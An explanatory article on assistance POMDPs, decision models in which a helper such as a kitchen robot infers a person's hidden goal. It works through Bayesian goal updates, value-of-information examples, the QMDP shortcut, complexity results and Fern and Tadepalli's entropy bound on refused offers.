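# Assistance POMDPs: modelling a robot that helps a human whose goals it must infer

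## Help as a decision problem with a hidden goal

An assistance POMDP is a mathematical model of a helper that does not know the goal of the person it helps. The helper, usually a robot or a computer program, has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour while its own actions are already saving the person effort or adding to it. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions under incomplete information. Researchers have used assistance POMDPs to build software that predicts which folder a computer user is trying to reach, and programs that help people build houses in a video game. The model also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because people can seldom write down everything they want in advance.

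Suppose a cook takes a bag of flour from a kitchen shelf while a household robot stands by. The robot knows where everything is and how to fetch it, but not whether the cook is planning pancakes or a cheese omelette, the only two possibilities. Both need eggs, only the pancakes need flour, and only the omelette needs cheese. The robot can bring an ingredient or keep watching, and if it brings the wrong one, the cook has to clear it away. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) tested their assistants in a similar computer-game kitchen with eight recipes. In our example, the robot is the assistant and the cook is the human, whom Fern and colleagues call "the agent".

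### From a visible state to a belief

Suppose first that the cook has said they are making pancakes, so the robot knows the goal. The robot then faces a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores what happens. In the kitchen, a state records where each ingredient is and what has gone into the bowl. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward.

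The value of an action, written Q, is the expected total reward from taking it now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. If each of the cook's actions has a reward of −1 and pancakes take four actions (fetch flour, fetch eggs, mix, fry), then fetching the flour first has a value of −4 for a cook working alone. Fetching the cheese first has a value of −6, because the cook takes it out, puts it back and then does the four actions.

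In a POMDP, the decision-maker receives observations instead of seeing the state, so the model also needs a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation fully reveals the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard reference in AI, applies techniques from operations research to choosing actions in a POMDP.

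When the state is hidden, the latest observation is no longer enough to choose well, and in general the policy has to depend on the whole history of actions and observations. That history grows without limit, but it can be replaced by the belief, a probability distribution over states given everything observed so far. As *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains, the belief summarises the history without loss, so a decision-maker that keeps only the belief can do as well as one that keeps the full history. The update from one belief to the next is a fixed calculation. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes explicit that the only randomness is in which observation arrives. Every POMDP can therefore be rewritten as a belief MDP, in which the belief is the visible state.

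### The assistance POMDP

In the robot's kitchen almost everything is in plain view. The flour is on the counter and the robot saw the cook put it there. Only the dish is hidden. An assistance POMDP is a POMDP with exactly this shape: its state is a pair (s, g), where s is a visible world state and g is the human's hidden goal. Fern and colleagues write the model, which they call a hidden-goal MDP, as a list of nine parts:

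⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | world states | where each ingredient is, what is in the bowl |
| G | possible goals | pancakes, omelette |
| A | the human's actions | take or put back an ingredient, mix, fry |
| A′ | the assistant's actions, usually including "do nothing" | bring an ingredient, wait |
| T | transitions: the probability that an action turns state s into s′ | taking the flour puts it on the counter |
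| R | reward, which depends on the state, the goal and the action | −1 for each action by the cook, 0 for the robot's |
| π | human model: the probability of each human action, given s and g | the cook mostly fetches what the dish needs |
| I_S | probabilities of the starting states | everything is on the shelves |
| I_G | prior: probabilities of the goals before any action | pancakes 0.3, omelette 0.7 |

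Each episode begins with a starting state drawn from I_S and a goal drawn from I_G. The human and the assistant then take turns until the dish is done or time runs out. They share one reward function, defined from the human's point of view, so the assistant has no interests of its own to weigh against the cook's. Its task is to maximise the expected total reward of the episode.

A more recent paper, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), replaces the goal g with "reward parameters" θ, lets both parties act at every time step, and discounts later rewards. The parameters can be anything that specifies the task. For a programming assistant, they could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

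There are two parties in this kitchen but only one decision-maker in the model, and the part that makes this possible is π. A 2006 workshop version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* shows the construction step by step. The only actions in the POMDP are the assistant's. When the assistant brings the eggs, the world state changes according to T and the goal stays put. When the assistant does nothing, the model draws a human action from π and applies that action to the world. The chance of moving from s to s′ while the assistant waits is therefore

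P(s′ | s, g, wait) = Σₐ π(a | s, g) · T(s, g, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the human's actions. The reward for waiting is, in the same way, the average reward of whatever the human does next. The cook has become part of the kitchen: a source of events whose probabilities depend on a hidden fact, much as a patient's symptoms depend on a hidden illness.

This step needs a fixed human model. The cook may respond to what is on the counter, including things the robot put there, but does not hold up the flour as a hint to the robot, because the human in Fern and colleagues' model is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. If the human also chooses a strategy with the assistant in mind, the problem becomes an assistance game, a two-player version with one shared reward. The meaning of an action is then no longer fixed in advance, because what the assistant should conclude from it depends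 on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done for other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

The model has had several names. Its closest ancestor is a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, described by Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005) in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*. That system also used a POMDP, but the goal was always the same and the hidden quantity was how well the person responded to prompts. Fern and colleagues made the goal hidden and called the model an "assistant POMDP" in the 2007 conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and the 2014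 article kept it. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the two-player version as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw and colleagues use "assistance POMDP" for the single-agent POMDP whose solution is the best reply to a fixed human policy in such a game. They credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the best reply can be found this way.

### Reading the goal from an action

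Each human action is evidence about the goal, and Bayes' rule says how much. Let h be the history so far, s the present world state and a the action the human has just taken. Then

P(g | h, a) = P(a | h, g) · P(g | h) / P(a | h)

The human model looks only at the present state and the goal, so P(a | h, g) is simply π(a | s, g). The denominator is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities add up to one. That leaves

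P(g | h, a) ∝ P(g | h) · π(a | s, g)

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance that a person with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results. The assistant's own actions don't change the belief, since it chose them without seeing the goal. If the world reacted differently for different goals, which Fern and colleagues allow, those reactions would be evidence too. Sometimes the assistant sees only the result of an action, such as flour on the counter after it had looked away. For each goal, it then has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced that result.

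The calculation needs numbers for π. A common choice is to assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are likelier but mistakes occur:

π(a | s, g) = exp(K · Q(s, a, g)) / Z

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s for someone with goal g, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and K sets how reliably the human picks the best actions. The human picks at random when K = 0 and almost always picks a best action when K is large. Fern and colleagues compute the Q-values as if there were no assistant, then use the formula as a first guess and correct it with counts of what a particular user does.

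Now the flour. To keep the arithmetic short, let the cook's first action be one of three fetches. An omelette also takes four actions (eggs, cheese, mix, fry), and fetching an ingredient that the dish does not need wastes two. With K = 1 the formula gives these probabilities:

| First action | Value if pancakes | Value if omelette | Probability if pancakes | Probability if omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
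| take flour | −4 | −6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| take eggs | −4 | −4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| take cheese | −6 | −4 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in pancakes and 0.7 in an omelette. When the cook takes the flour, the robot multiplies each belief by the probability of that action given the goal. This gives 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14 for pancakes and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for the omelette. Rescaling the unrounded products to sum to 1 gives a belief in pancakes of 0.76. If the cook had taken the eggs, the robot would have multiplied both beliefs by the same factor, and its belief in pancakes would still be 0.3.

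How far the belief moves depends heavily on K. With K = 2, which describes a more careful cook, the same bag of flour takes the belief in pancakes to 0.96. With K = 0.5 it reaches only 0.54. The two cases differ only in how often the assistant assumes people reach for the wrong thing. Real people do not follow the formula closely. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a human model that approximates Boltzmann rationality in the building game Minecraft and found that it predicted actual players' moves poorly.

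### Why one policy has to infer and act

Suppose eggs and flour end up on the counter on two mornings. On Monday the cook takes out the eggs and the robot, guessing, adds the flour. On Tuesday the cook takes out the flour and the robot adds the eggs. The world state is the same, but the robot's belief that the dish is pancakes is 0.30 on Monday and 0.76 on Tuesday. Bringing the cheese next saves the cook one action if the dish is an omelette, but gives the cook one more thing to put away if it is pancakes. Counting only these actions, bringing the cheese saves 0.4 of an action on average on Monday and adds about half an action on Tuesday. A policy based only on the world state would have to choose the same action on both days. The assistant's policy must therefore depend on the history, or on the world state together with the belief, a pair that can replace the history. With two possible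 dishes, the belief is a single number.

If one program identifies the dish and another starts helping only once the first is sure, the cook may have fetched everything before the help begins. An assistant can also do a good deal before it is sure. Fern and Tadepalli mention three options: ask the person, help with the most likely goal, or take actions that serve many goals at once, such as bringing the eggs. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) give another example of the last option in *NOPA*, a method for assistants in simulated homes. A robot sees a person pick up two forks and infers that they are setting places for two, but it cannot tell whether they will use the dining table or the coffee table. It hands over two plates and leaves the choice of table to the person.

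Helping also changes what the robot observes. If the robot brings the eggs before the cook has touched anything, it saves an action whichever dish the cook is making. It also removes the one fetch that gives no evidence about the dish. The cook's next fetch is now flour or cheese, and with K = 1 a pancake-maker takes the flour with probability 0.88 and an omelette-maker with probability 0.12. Without the robot's help, the cook's first move would have had a 47% chance of leaving the robot's belief about the dish unchanged.

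The mathematics puts both effects into one score. Write b for the belief over goals and V(s, b) for the best total reward the assistant can expect from here on. Then

V(s, b) = max over a′ of { expected reward of a′ + expected V(s′, b′) }

where a′ ranges over the assistant's actions, and s′ and b′ are the world state and the belief that follow. An action can score well because it saves work at once, because it leaves the kitchen in a better state, or because it leads to a sharper belief that makes later help more accurate. The gain from a sharper belief is the value of information. Nobody has to program curiosity or caution separately, since asking, waiting and fetching all compete on the same scale. Computing V exactly is another matter: it is out of reach for all but very small problems, and much of the practical work uses shortcuts such as QMDP, which scores each action as if all doubt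 about the goal will vanish after the next step.

### The standard assumptions

The basic model rests on four assumptions, each of which fails somewhere in practice.

- The assistant has a complete list of possible goals. Fern and colleagues see no clear way to learn that list from observation, because goals, unlike states and actions, never appear directly. In their systems a designer writes it beforehand.
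- The goal stays the same for the whole episode. People do change their minds. In informal trials before the 2006 workshop paper, Fern and colleagues saw users switch goals halfway, and in the study itself they assigned the goals to prevent it. Puig and colleagues leave room for change with a second transition function, which gives the probability that one goal replaces another.
- The assistant knows the human model, or can learn a good enough one. The human need not be competent, since π can be any rule at all. But it is a rule that takes the goal as given and looks only at the present state, so the human knows what they want, has no memory and does not plan around the assistant.
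- Both sides see the world, and the assistant also sees what the human does. Puig and colleagues call the fully visible world a common assumption in work on unknown goals. It already breaks down when a cook opens the fridge to find out what there is, an example Fern and colleagues give, because the assistant then has to recognise that the cook is looking for information and not for the milk. In a repeated assistance game that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, analysed in 2026, the human sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees nothing but the human's actions.

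## When to act, watch or ask: an example with two goals

The kitchen robot could help or keep watching. Many assistants can also ask the human what they want. A problem with only two possible goals is small enough to show exactly when each choice is best.

A human wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant believes with probability p that it is tea. The assistant can make one trip to the pantry. Bringing the right drink earns 10 points and bringing the wrong one loses 10. Before it goes, it can ask the human, which loses 2 points for the interruption and always gets a true answer. It can also watch the human's next move, such as reaching for the teapot or the coffee filter, which points to the true goal with probability 0.8. The assistant may watch as often as it likes, losing 1 point for the delay each time, and each move is fresh evidence.

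The tea-or-coffee problem resembles the tiger problem, a POMDP that an MIT course (2025) uses as an example. An agent has to open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one (−100) and an escape behind the other (+10). It can also listen for the tiger (−1), which is accurate 85% of the time. Unlike the tiger problem, the tea-or-coffee problem includes a person who knows which drink is right.

### Three plans at p = 0.6

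Suppose tea is slightly likelier, with p = 0.6.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| fetch tea now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| watch once, then fetch | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
| ask, then fetch | 10 − 2 | 8 |

In the middle row the assistant fetches whatever the move points to, because by Bayes' rule a move towards the teapot raises the belief in tea to 0.86 and a move towards the coffee filter lowers it to 0.27. Watching several times helps only a little. If the assistant never asks, its best rule is to watch until the moves towards one drink outnumber those towards the other by two. That earns about 5.9 on average, well short of 8.

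### What information is worth

To put a number on the value of information, compare the expected reward after learning something with the reward for acting at once. Decision analysts were using versions of this measure by around 1960, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Write U(b) for the best expected reward from fetching at once with belief b, and b_o for the belief after observation o. Then

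value of information = Σₒ P(o) · U(b_o) − U(b)

At p = 0.6, U(b) is 2. With a true answer the assistant would earn 10, so the answer adds 8. With one observed move it would earn 6, so the move adds 4. After subtracting the penalties of 2 for asking and 1 for watching, the assistant gains 6 from asking and 3 from watching once, which matches the differences in the table.

The textbook chapter *Simple Decisions* gives the formula in a general form. It notes that the value of information is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what it learns, and is zero when no possible observation would change the choice. Another textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, adds that a noisy sensor of a fact cannot be worth more than perfect information about it. In this example, observing a single move therefore cannot be worth more than the answer to the question.

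When p is above 0.6, a true answer is worth 20(1 − p), because a wrong drink is 20 points worse than the right one. This is more than the 2 points lost by asking as long as p is below 0.9. Watching a single move, if the assistant must fetch straight afterwards, is worth 16 − 20p, which falls to zero at p = 0.8. Above 0.8, tea remains the more likely drink even after a move towards the coffee filter, so the assistant would fetch tea either way. Close to p = 0.9, the best policy differs from the one these values suggest, which is to ask below 0.9, fetch above it and never watch.

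### Why there is a narrow band for watching

The sums left out a plan: watch once, fetch tea if the move points to tea, and ask if it points to coffee. There are three cases to add up:

- The human wants tea and the move points to tea, with probability 0.8p. The assistant earns 10.
- The human wants coffee but the move points to tea, with probability 0.2(1 − p). The assistant loses 10.
- The move points to coffee, with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. The assistant asks and earns 8.

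After subtracting 1 for watching, the plan is worth 3.4 + 5.2p.

| p | Fetch tea | Ask | Watch, then fetch or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 7.82 |
| 0.89 | 7.80 | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| 0.90 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.08 |
| 0.92 | 8.40 | 8.00 | 8.18 |
| 0.95 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 8.34 |

Watching is better than asking when 3.4 + 5.2p > 8, or p above about 0.885. Fetching is better than watching when 20p − 10 > 3.4 + 5.2p, or p above about 0.905. So when tea is the likelier drink, the best policy is to ask below about 0.885, watch between 0.885 and 0.905, and fetch above that. When coffee is likelier, the same thresholds apply to 1 − p. A robot that starts in the watching range should never watch twice, because a move towards tea raises p to about 0.97, where fetching is best, and a move towards coffee lowers it to between 0.66 and 0.71, where asking is best.

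The band exists because a look loses fewer points than a question and can make the question unnecessary. At p = 0.9, fetching at once falls 2 points short of the ideal 10 on average, and so does asking. Watching first falls 1.92 short: 1 point for the look, 0.52 because the assistant still has to ask 26% of the time, and 0.4 because in 2% of cases it brings tea to someone who wanted coffee.

The advantage is only 0.08 points, and it would disappear if watching cost more than 1.08. But it shows why valuing each observation separately can mislead. *Simple Decisions* describes a common procedure that repeatedly picks the observation with the highest value after costs and stops when no observation is worth its cost, but warns that this is only a heuristic. At p = 0.9, the procedure would value watching at zero and rate asking as barely worth its cost. It would miss the plan in which the robot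 watches first and uses what it sees to decide whether to ask.

### Boiling the water first

So far, every action before the trip to the pantry has served only to gather information. As *The Value of Information and Control* points out, most actions also change the world directly. Suppose the assistant can boil water, which both drinks need. Boiling is worth 3 points, before or after the trip, and while the assistant fills the kettle it sees the human's next move for free. The water needs boiling only once. Take p = 0.8:

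| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| fetch tea, then boil | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| ask, then boil and fetch | 8 + 3 | 11 |
| boil, then fetch tea or ask | 3 + 6 + 2.56 | 11.56 |

In the last plan, the human moves towards the teapot with probability 0.68. The assistant's belief that the human wants tea then rises to 0.94, so it fetches tea. This branch contributes 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 6. With probability 0.32, the human moves towards the coffee filter, which leaves the two drinks equally likely, so the assistant asks. This branch contributes 0.32 × 8 = 2.56.

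Boiling first beats asking first because 68% of the time no question is needed. Skipping the question saves 1.36 points on average, while occasional wrong drinks lose 0.8, for a net gain of 0.56. At p = 0.6 there would be no gain, because the assistant would still do best to ask whichever way the human moved, and both plans would earn 11. Boiling first is strictly better when p is between about 0.66 and 0.97. In this problem it is never worse than another order, because the extra observation has no penalty.

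Boiling the water, like bringing the eggs in the earlier kitchen, makes progress before the robot knows the human's goal. But the step has to help with every likely goal. If boiling water gained 3 points for a tea drinker but lost 3 for a coffee drinker, boiling first would earn 10.36 at p = 0.8, while asking first and then boiling only for tea would earn 10.4.

### The QMDP shortcut

With two drinks, a short calculation finds the best policy. Larger problems need an approximation such as QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The name comes from the Q-values of an MDP.

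QMDP first solves the problem separately for each goal, as if the assistant could see that goal. This gives an ordinary value Q(s, g, a) for each action a in world state s with goal g. It then averages those values using the current belief:

QMDP score of a = Σ_g b(g) · Q(s, g, a)

The assistant takes the action with the highest score. Calculating the scores takes little compute because it only requires solving ordinary MDPs. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the work per pass as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

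The average takes the present doubt into account, but each Q-value assumes that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. In the first version of the problem, without the kettle, an assistant that knows the goal earns 10 by fetching. QMDP therefore scores watching at −1 + 10 = 9 and asking at −2 + 10 = 8, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.6 the scores compare with the true values as follows, where the true value assumes the best possible choices afterwards:

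| Action | True value | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|
| fetch tea | 2 | 2 |
| watch | 7 | 9 |
| ask | 8 | 8 |

QMDP values fetching correctly, because fetching ends the problem, and asking correctly, because the answer removes all doubt. Its only error is to assume that one ambiguous move reveals the goal. Watching has a smaller penalty than asking, so the assistant keeps watching until 20p − 10 exceeds 9, which happens when p passes 0.95. Starting from 0.6, it watches 3.7 times on average and brings the right drink 97% of the time. Its average reward, after subtracting the penalties for watching, is about 5.6, compared with 8 for asking at the start.

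If the human sits reading a newspaper and does nothing that reveals their goal, the assistant's belief stays at 0.6. Watching still scores 9, so the assistant waits forever and loses a point each time.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) argues that QMDP gives a planner no incentive to gain information, and finds the same fault in hindsight optimisation, a related shortcut that assumes the uncertainty cannot be changed. *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Hauskrecht, 2000) points out that a QMDP controller may still choose investigative actions, even ones that would be pointless if the state were visible. The tea-or-coffee assistant fits both accounts. It watches repeatedly, but its score for watching would be the same whether the moves were 99% reliable or pure noise. Any drop in its uncertainty is "merely incidental", as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous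 POMDPs* (2025) says of QMDP in general.

### Repairs, and cases where the shortcut is harmless

One remedy is to look ahead a step or two and use QMDP only for what comes after. At p = 0.6, one step of lookahead cuts the score for watching from 9 to 8, the same as for asking. A second step cuts it to about 7.1, so the assistant asks. Hauskrecht tested one-step lookahead in a maze with 20 rooms, where a robot with unreliable sensors had to find a target room. Lookahead tended to earn more reward than choosing by QMDP score alone, but took longer to pick each action.

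Hauskrecht also proposed the fast informed bound, a refinement of QMDP that takes some account of what the decision-maker will observe. It allows for several next states that could produce the same observation. In a standard assistance POMDP, the goal is fixed and the world is visible, so once the goal is given, the observation leaves only one possible next state and the bound gives the same scores as QMDP.

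Planners that simulate many possible futures avoid QMDP's assumption but can still gather too little information. POMCP, a widely used planner of this kind, would find the right balance if it had unlimited time. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that POMCP tends to run fewer simulations of actions that gather information, because they delay the reward. The benefit of these actions appears only if later steps in the simulation use the information well.

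QMDP scores are useful even when they lead to poor actions. QMDP assumes the robot will know the goal after one step, which can only help, so the highest score is never below the true value of the best policy. At p = 0.6 the highest score is 9 and the true value is 8. Slower, more exact solvers can start from this upper bound and tighten it. Course slides from MIT (2026) suggest using QMDP this way in SARSOP, a solver that closes the gap between an upper and a lower bound. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) introduced bounds tighter than the fast informed bound, which sped up such solvers on a wide range of benchmarks even though the bounds took longer to compute.

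According to the textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning*, QMDP can choose actions well when the best policy doesn't need to give up reward to gather information. The chapter gives a driver's look over the shoulder before changing lanes as an example of an action whose value QMDP may get wrong. In the tea-or-coffee problem, QMDP would be exactly right if the human's next move always revealed the drink. It would also be right if the wrong drink were only 2 points worse than the right one, because fetching the likelier drink at once would then be best. Even cruder rules can work well where help can never do harm. Fern and colleagues prove, for a restricted model of this kind, a limit on how much a short-sighted rule can lose.

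Some assistants for people with unknown goals use QMDP. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses it in simulated homes and in puzzles with locked doors. In this model the human can speak but the assistant cannot ask questions, so the assistant never has to choose between asking and watching, though it could still overestimate the value of waiting.

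The shortcut can also be right at one step and wrong at the next. In the version with the kettle, QMDP gives boiling the highest score, 13, so the assistant rightly boils the water first, but then it wrongly goes back to watching. From p = 0.8 it earns about 9.85 on average, while the best policy earns 11.56.

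## The hidden-goal model: theory and three tests

Shortcuts such as QMDP make sense only if the best policy is too hard to compute. Fern and Tadepalli asked how hard it is to compute, in what they believed was the first formal study of the question, and how much worse a simple rule does than the best policy. The same group had already tested simple rules with people in 2006 and 2007. The 2014 article combines the theory and the experiments.

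### Why the best policy is hard to find

A hidden-goal MDP looks much easier to solve than an ordinary POMDP because only the goal is hidden, it never changes, and every human action may be evidence of it. The model is like a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which.

Fern and Tadepalli measured the difficulty of planning by asking whether any policy for a given model can reach a target expected reward within a time limit. For POMDPs in general, this yes-or-no question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. If a POMDP's actions have no random effects, the question is only NP-complete, which most theorists think is easier. For hidden-goal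 MDPs, it is PSPACE-complete even when nothing in the world is random.

The proof turns a known PSPACE-complete puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has variables that can be 0 or 1 and a list of clauses that must all hold, for example:

∀x ∃y: (x or y) and (not x or not y)

In words, for every x there is some y that makes both clauses true. This formula is true, because y can always be the opposite of x.

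In the matching assistance problem, each clause is a possible goal, and the human's goal is one chosen at random. The human and the assistant set the variables in the order they appear in the formula. The human sets the "for every" variables by flipping a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. The reward is 1 if the human's clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the human flips a coin for x and the assistant replies with the opposite value. Both clauses are then true, so the expected reward is 1. If the assistant instead has to set y before the coin flip, the formula becomes ∃y ∀x. Picking y = 1 makes "x or y" always true, but "not x or not y" is true only half the time. The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and picking y = 0 gives the same. This version of the formula is false, and no policy reaches 1.

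In general, if a formula is true, some policy satisfies every clause however the coin lands. If it is false, every policy fails on at least one clause for at least one sequence of flips, so its average is below 1. An algorithm that could quickly plan for any hidden-goal MDP could therefore quickly decide any quantified Boolean formula. All the randomness comes from the human's coin, so this holds even when the world itself is predictable.

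Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological". The coin flips don't depend on the clause the human holds, so the assistant learns almost nothing useful about the goal until the episode ends. A cook who wants pancakes, by contrast, chooses ingredients for pancakes, which gives the assistant evidence of the goal. The theorem concerns the worst case, and more ordinary kinds of help might still be manageable.

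### Help that people can refuse

Fern and Tadepalli attribute the difficulty to how much the general model allows. In it, the human may act so badly that their actions reveal nothing, the human may ignore useful help, and the assistant's help may do harm. Fern and Tadepalli then define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, that excludes all three cases.

For every human action aᵢ there is a helper action hᵢ, which amounts to an offer to help with aᵢ. In each world state s, a human with goal g finds certain actions acceptable, a set written Π(s, g). A round goes as follows:

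1. The assistant makes one offer, hᵢ.
2. If aᵢ is acceptable, the human takes it, and the reward is 1.
3. If aᵢ is not acceptable, the human takes some action that is, and the reward is 0.

The next state of the world depends only on the action the human takes, so a refused offer affects nothing but the assistant's knowledge.

Holding a door open fits this model because a person who wants to go another way can ignore the door. Autocomplete fits too. Fern and Tadepalli also mention Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", the cartoon helper in its office software, but it is a less convincing example because an offer that interrupts someone burdens them even if they refuse it, like the question that subtracts 2 points in the tea-or-coffee problem.

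Finding the best policy is still hard under these restrictions. If the world is random, the problem remains PSPACE-complete, because the coin flips in the proof can come from the world instead of the human. But the restrictions make it possible to prove that a very simple rule works well.

### How many offers the human will refuse

The human would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal. Any other assistant's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with that assistant, equals the number of its offers the human refuses.

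The simple rule keeps a list of the goals that the human's actions have not yet ruled out. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals under which the human would accept. It then makes the offer with the highest total. The rule is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next offer. It also keeps the prior odds among the remaining goals instead of using the full Bayesian belief.

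Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected number of refusals under this rule is at most the entropy of the prior. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = Σ_g p(g) · log₂(1/p(g))

where p(g) is the prior probability of goal g. The proof is short. Let M be the total prior probability of the goals still on the list, which is 1 at the start. Suppose the assistant offers to help with action a, and the human refuses and takes action b. The refusal rules out every goal for which a is acceptable, and the choice of b rules out every goal for which b is not. What is left depends on how much of M the offer covered:

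- If the goals that fit a made up at least half of M, crossing them out leaves at most half.
- If they made up less than half, so did the goals that fit b, because the assistant picked the offer with the highest total. Only goals that fit b can stay on the list, so less than half is left.

Each refusal therefore cuts M to half or less, and after n refusals M is at most 1/2ⁿ. The human's actual goal g always stays on the list, so p(g) cannot be larger than M. That gives p(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, or

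n ≤ log₂(1/p(g))

This is a limit on the number of refusals in any episode with goal g. Its average over the goals, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy.

If there are eight equally likely recipes, the first refusal leaves at most four, the second at most two and the third only one. So the cook refuses at most three offers, however long the recipe is. If the recipe has 20 steps, the cook accepts at least 17 offers.

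Most cooks have favourites. Suppose one of the eight dishes has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on down to two rare dishes with probability 1/128 each. The entropy falls to 1.98 bits, so the cook refuses fewer than two offers on average. The cook refuses at most one offer when making the favourite dish and at most seven when making either of the rare ones.

Fern and Tadepalli consider the entropy a natural limit. It is also roughly the average number of bits the human would need to tell the assistant the goal using the most efficient code. In this model the human never states the goal, but each refusal reveals at least one bit of information about it.

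No other rule could do much better in every case. Suppose eight goals lie at the ends of a path that forks three times, with left and right equally likely at each fork. Any offer is wrong half the time, so the human refuses 1.5 offers on average under any policy. With |G| goals arranged the same way, the average is (log₂|G|)/2, half the upper limit for equally likely goals. Fern and colleagues left the gap between this average and the upper limit as an open problem.

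### Wrong priors and easier cases

An assistant seldom knows the true probabilities of the goals. If it uses p′ when the true prior is p, the halving argument still works, but with p′ in place of p. The limit for goal g becomes log₂(1/p′(g)), and its average is

Σ_g p(g) · log₂(1/p′(g)) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p′)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p′ is from p and is zero when they are equal. The wrong prior can add at most this divergence to the limit.

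In the example with favourite dishes, suppose the assistant wrongly treats all eight as equally likely. The divergence is 1.02, so the limit on the average number of refusals rises from 1.98 to 3, but the limit for the rare dishes falls from seven to three. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can always treat the goals as equally likely, which guarantees at most log₂|G| refusals in any episode. Misplaced confidence is more dangerous. If a program gives probability 1/1000 to a folder that its user opens every day, the guarantee weakens to nine refusals, and if it gives probability zero, there is no guarantee.

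The myopic rule is exactly optimal on average for humans whose goals each leave only one acceptable action in each situation. The assistant's offers then don't influence what the human does, so they cannot change what happens next or what the assistant learns. The assistant therefore gains nothing by giving up the next acceptance for the sake of later ones.

If the world is predictable as well, a computer can quickly find the policy with the fewest refusals in the worst case. The method draws the human's possible paths as a tree that branches wherever different goals require different actions. It gives every end point rank 0, then works backwards, giving each fork the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two branches tie for highest. The rank at the start of the tree is the smallest number of refusals that any policy can guarantee.

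The shape of a task can matter more than the number of goals. A tree that splits eight goals evenly has rank 3, but if the goals branch off a long path one at a time, the rank is only 1. This is because the assistant keeps offering to help with the long path, and the human refuses once, when leaving it.

The worst-case problem becomes hard again if the human has even two acceptable actions. It is NP-complete even in a predictable world, because an offer can now steer the human from one acceptable path to another.

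### An assistant for messier tasks

The assumptions of the helper-action model don't hold for a robot in a real kitchen, because if it brings the wrong ingredient, someone has to put it back. Fern and colleagues had no guarantees for tasks like this, and they built their assistant from approximations. After each human action, the assistant updates its belief about the goal. It then scores every available action, including doing nothing, and takes the best one.

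Fern and colleagues expected short-sighted scores to be good enough because people pursuing a goal tend to reveal it quickly. If a few moves reveal the goal whatever the assistant does, the assistant has little reason to act just to gather information. The assistant could not ask the human questions, but Fern and colleagues thought a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle questions.

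The assistant can score an action in several ways:

- **QMDP:** The program averages the values for known goals, as in the tea-or-coffee problem. Those values depend on the human model, so in principle the program has to update them whenever it learns more about the user. A cheaper version keeps using a default human model.
- **Rollouts:** The program simulates the action and then lets a simulated human finish the task alone. It repeats this for each goal and averages the number of actions the human needed.
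- **Sparse look-ahead:** The program samples a few possible futures. In each one it draws a goal from the belief and a human action that suits the goal, updates the belief and continues for a fixed number of steps. It scores the end points with one of the cheaper methods. This can show the benefit of learning something, but the work grows exponentially with the number of steps.

QMDP overestimates how much the assistant will help in the future, because it assumes that the assistant will know the human's goal from the next step onward. Rollouts underestimate it, because they assume that the assistant will never help again.

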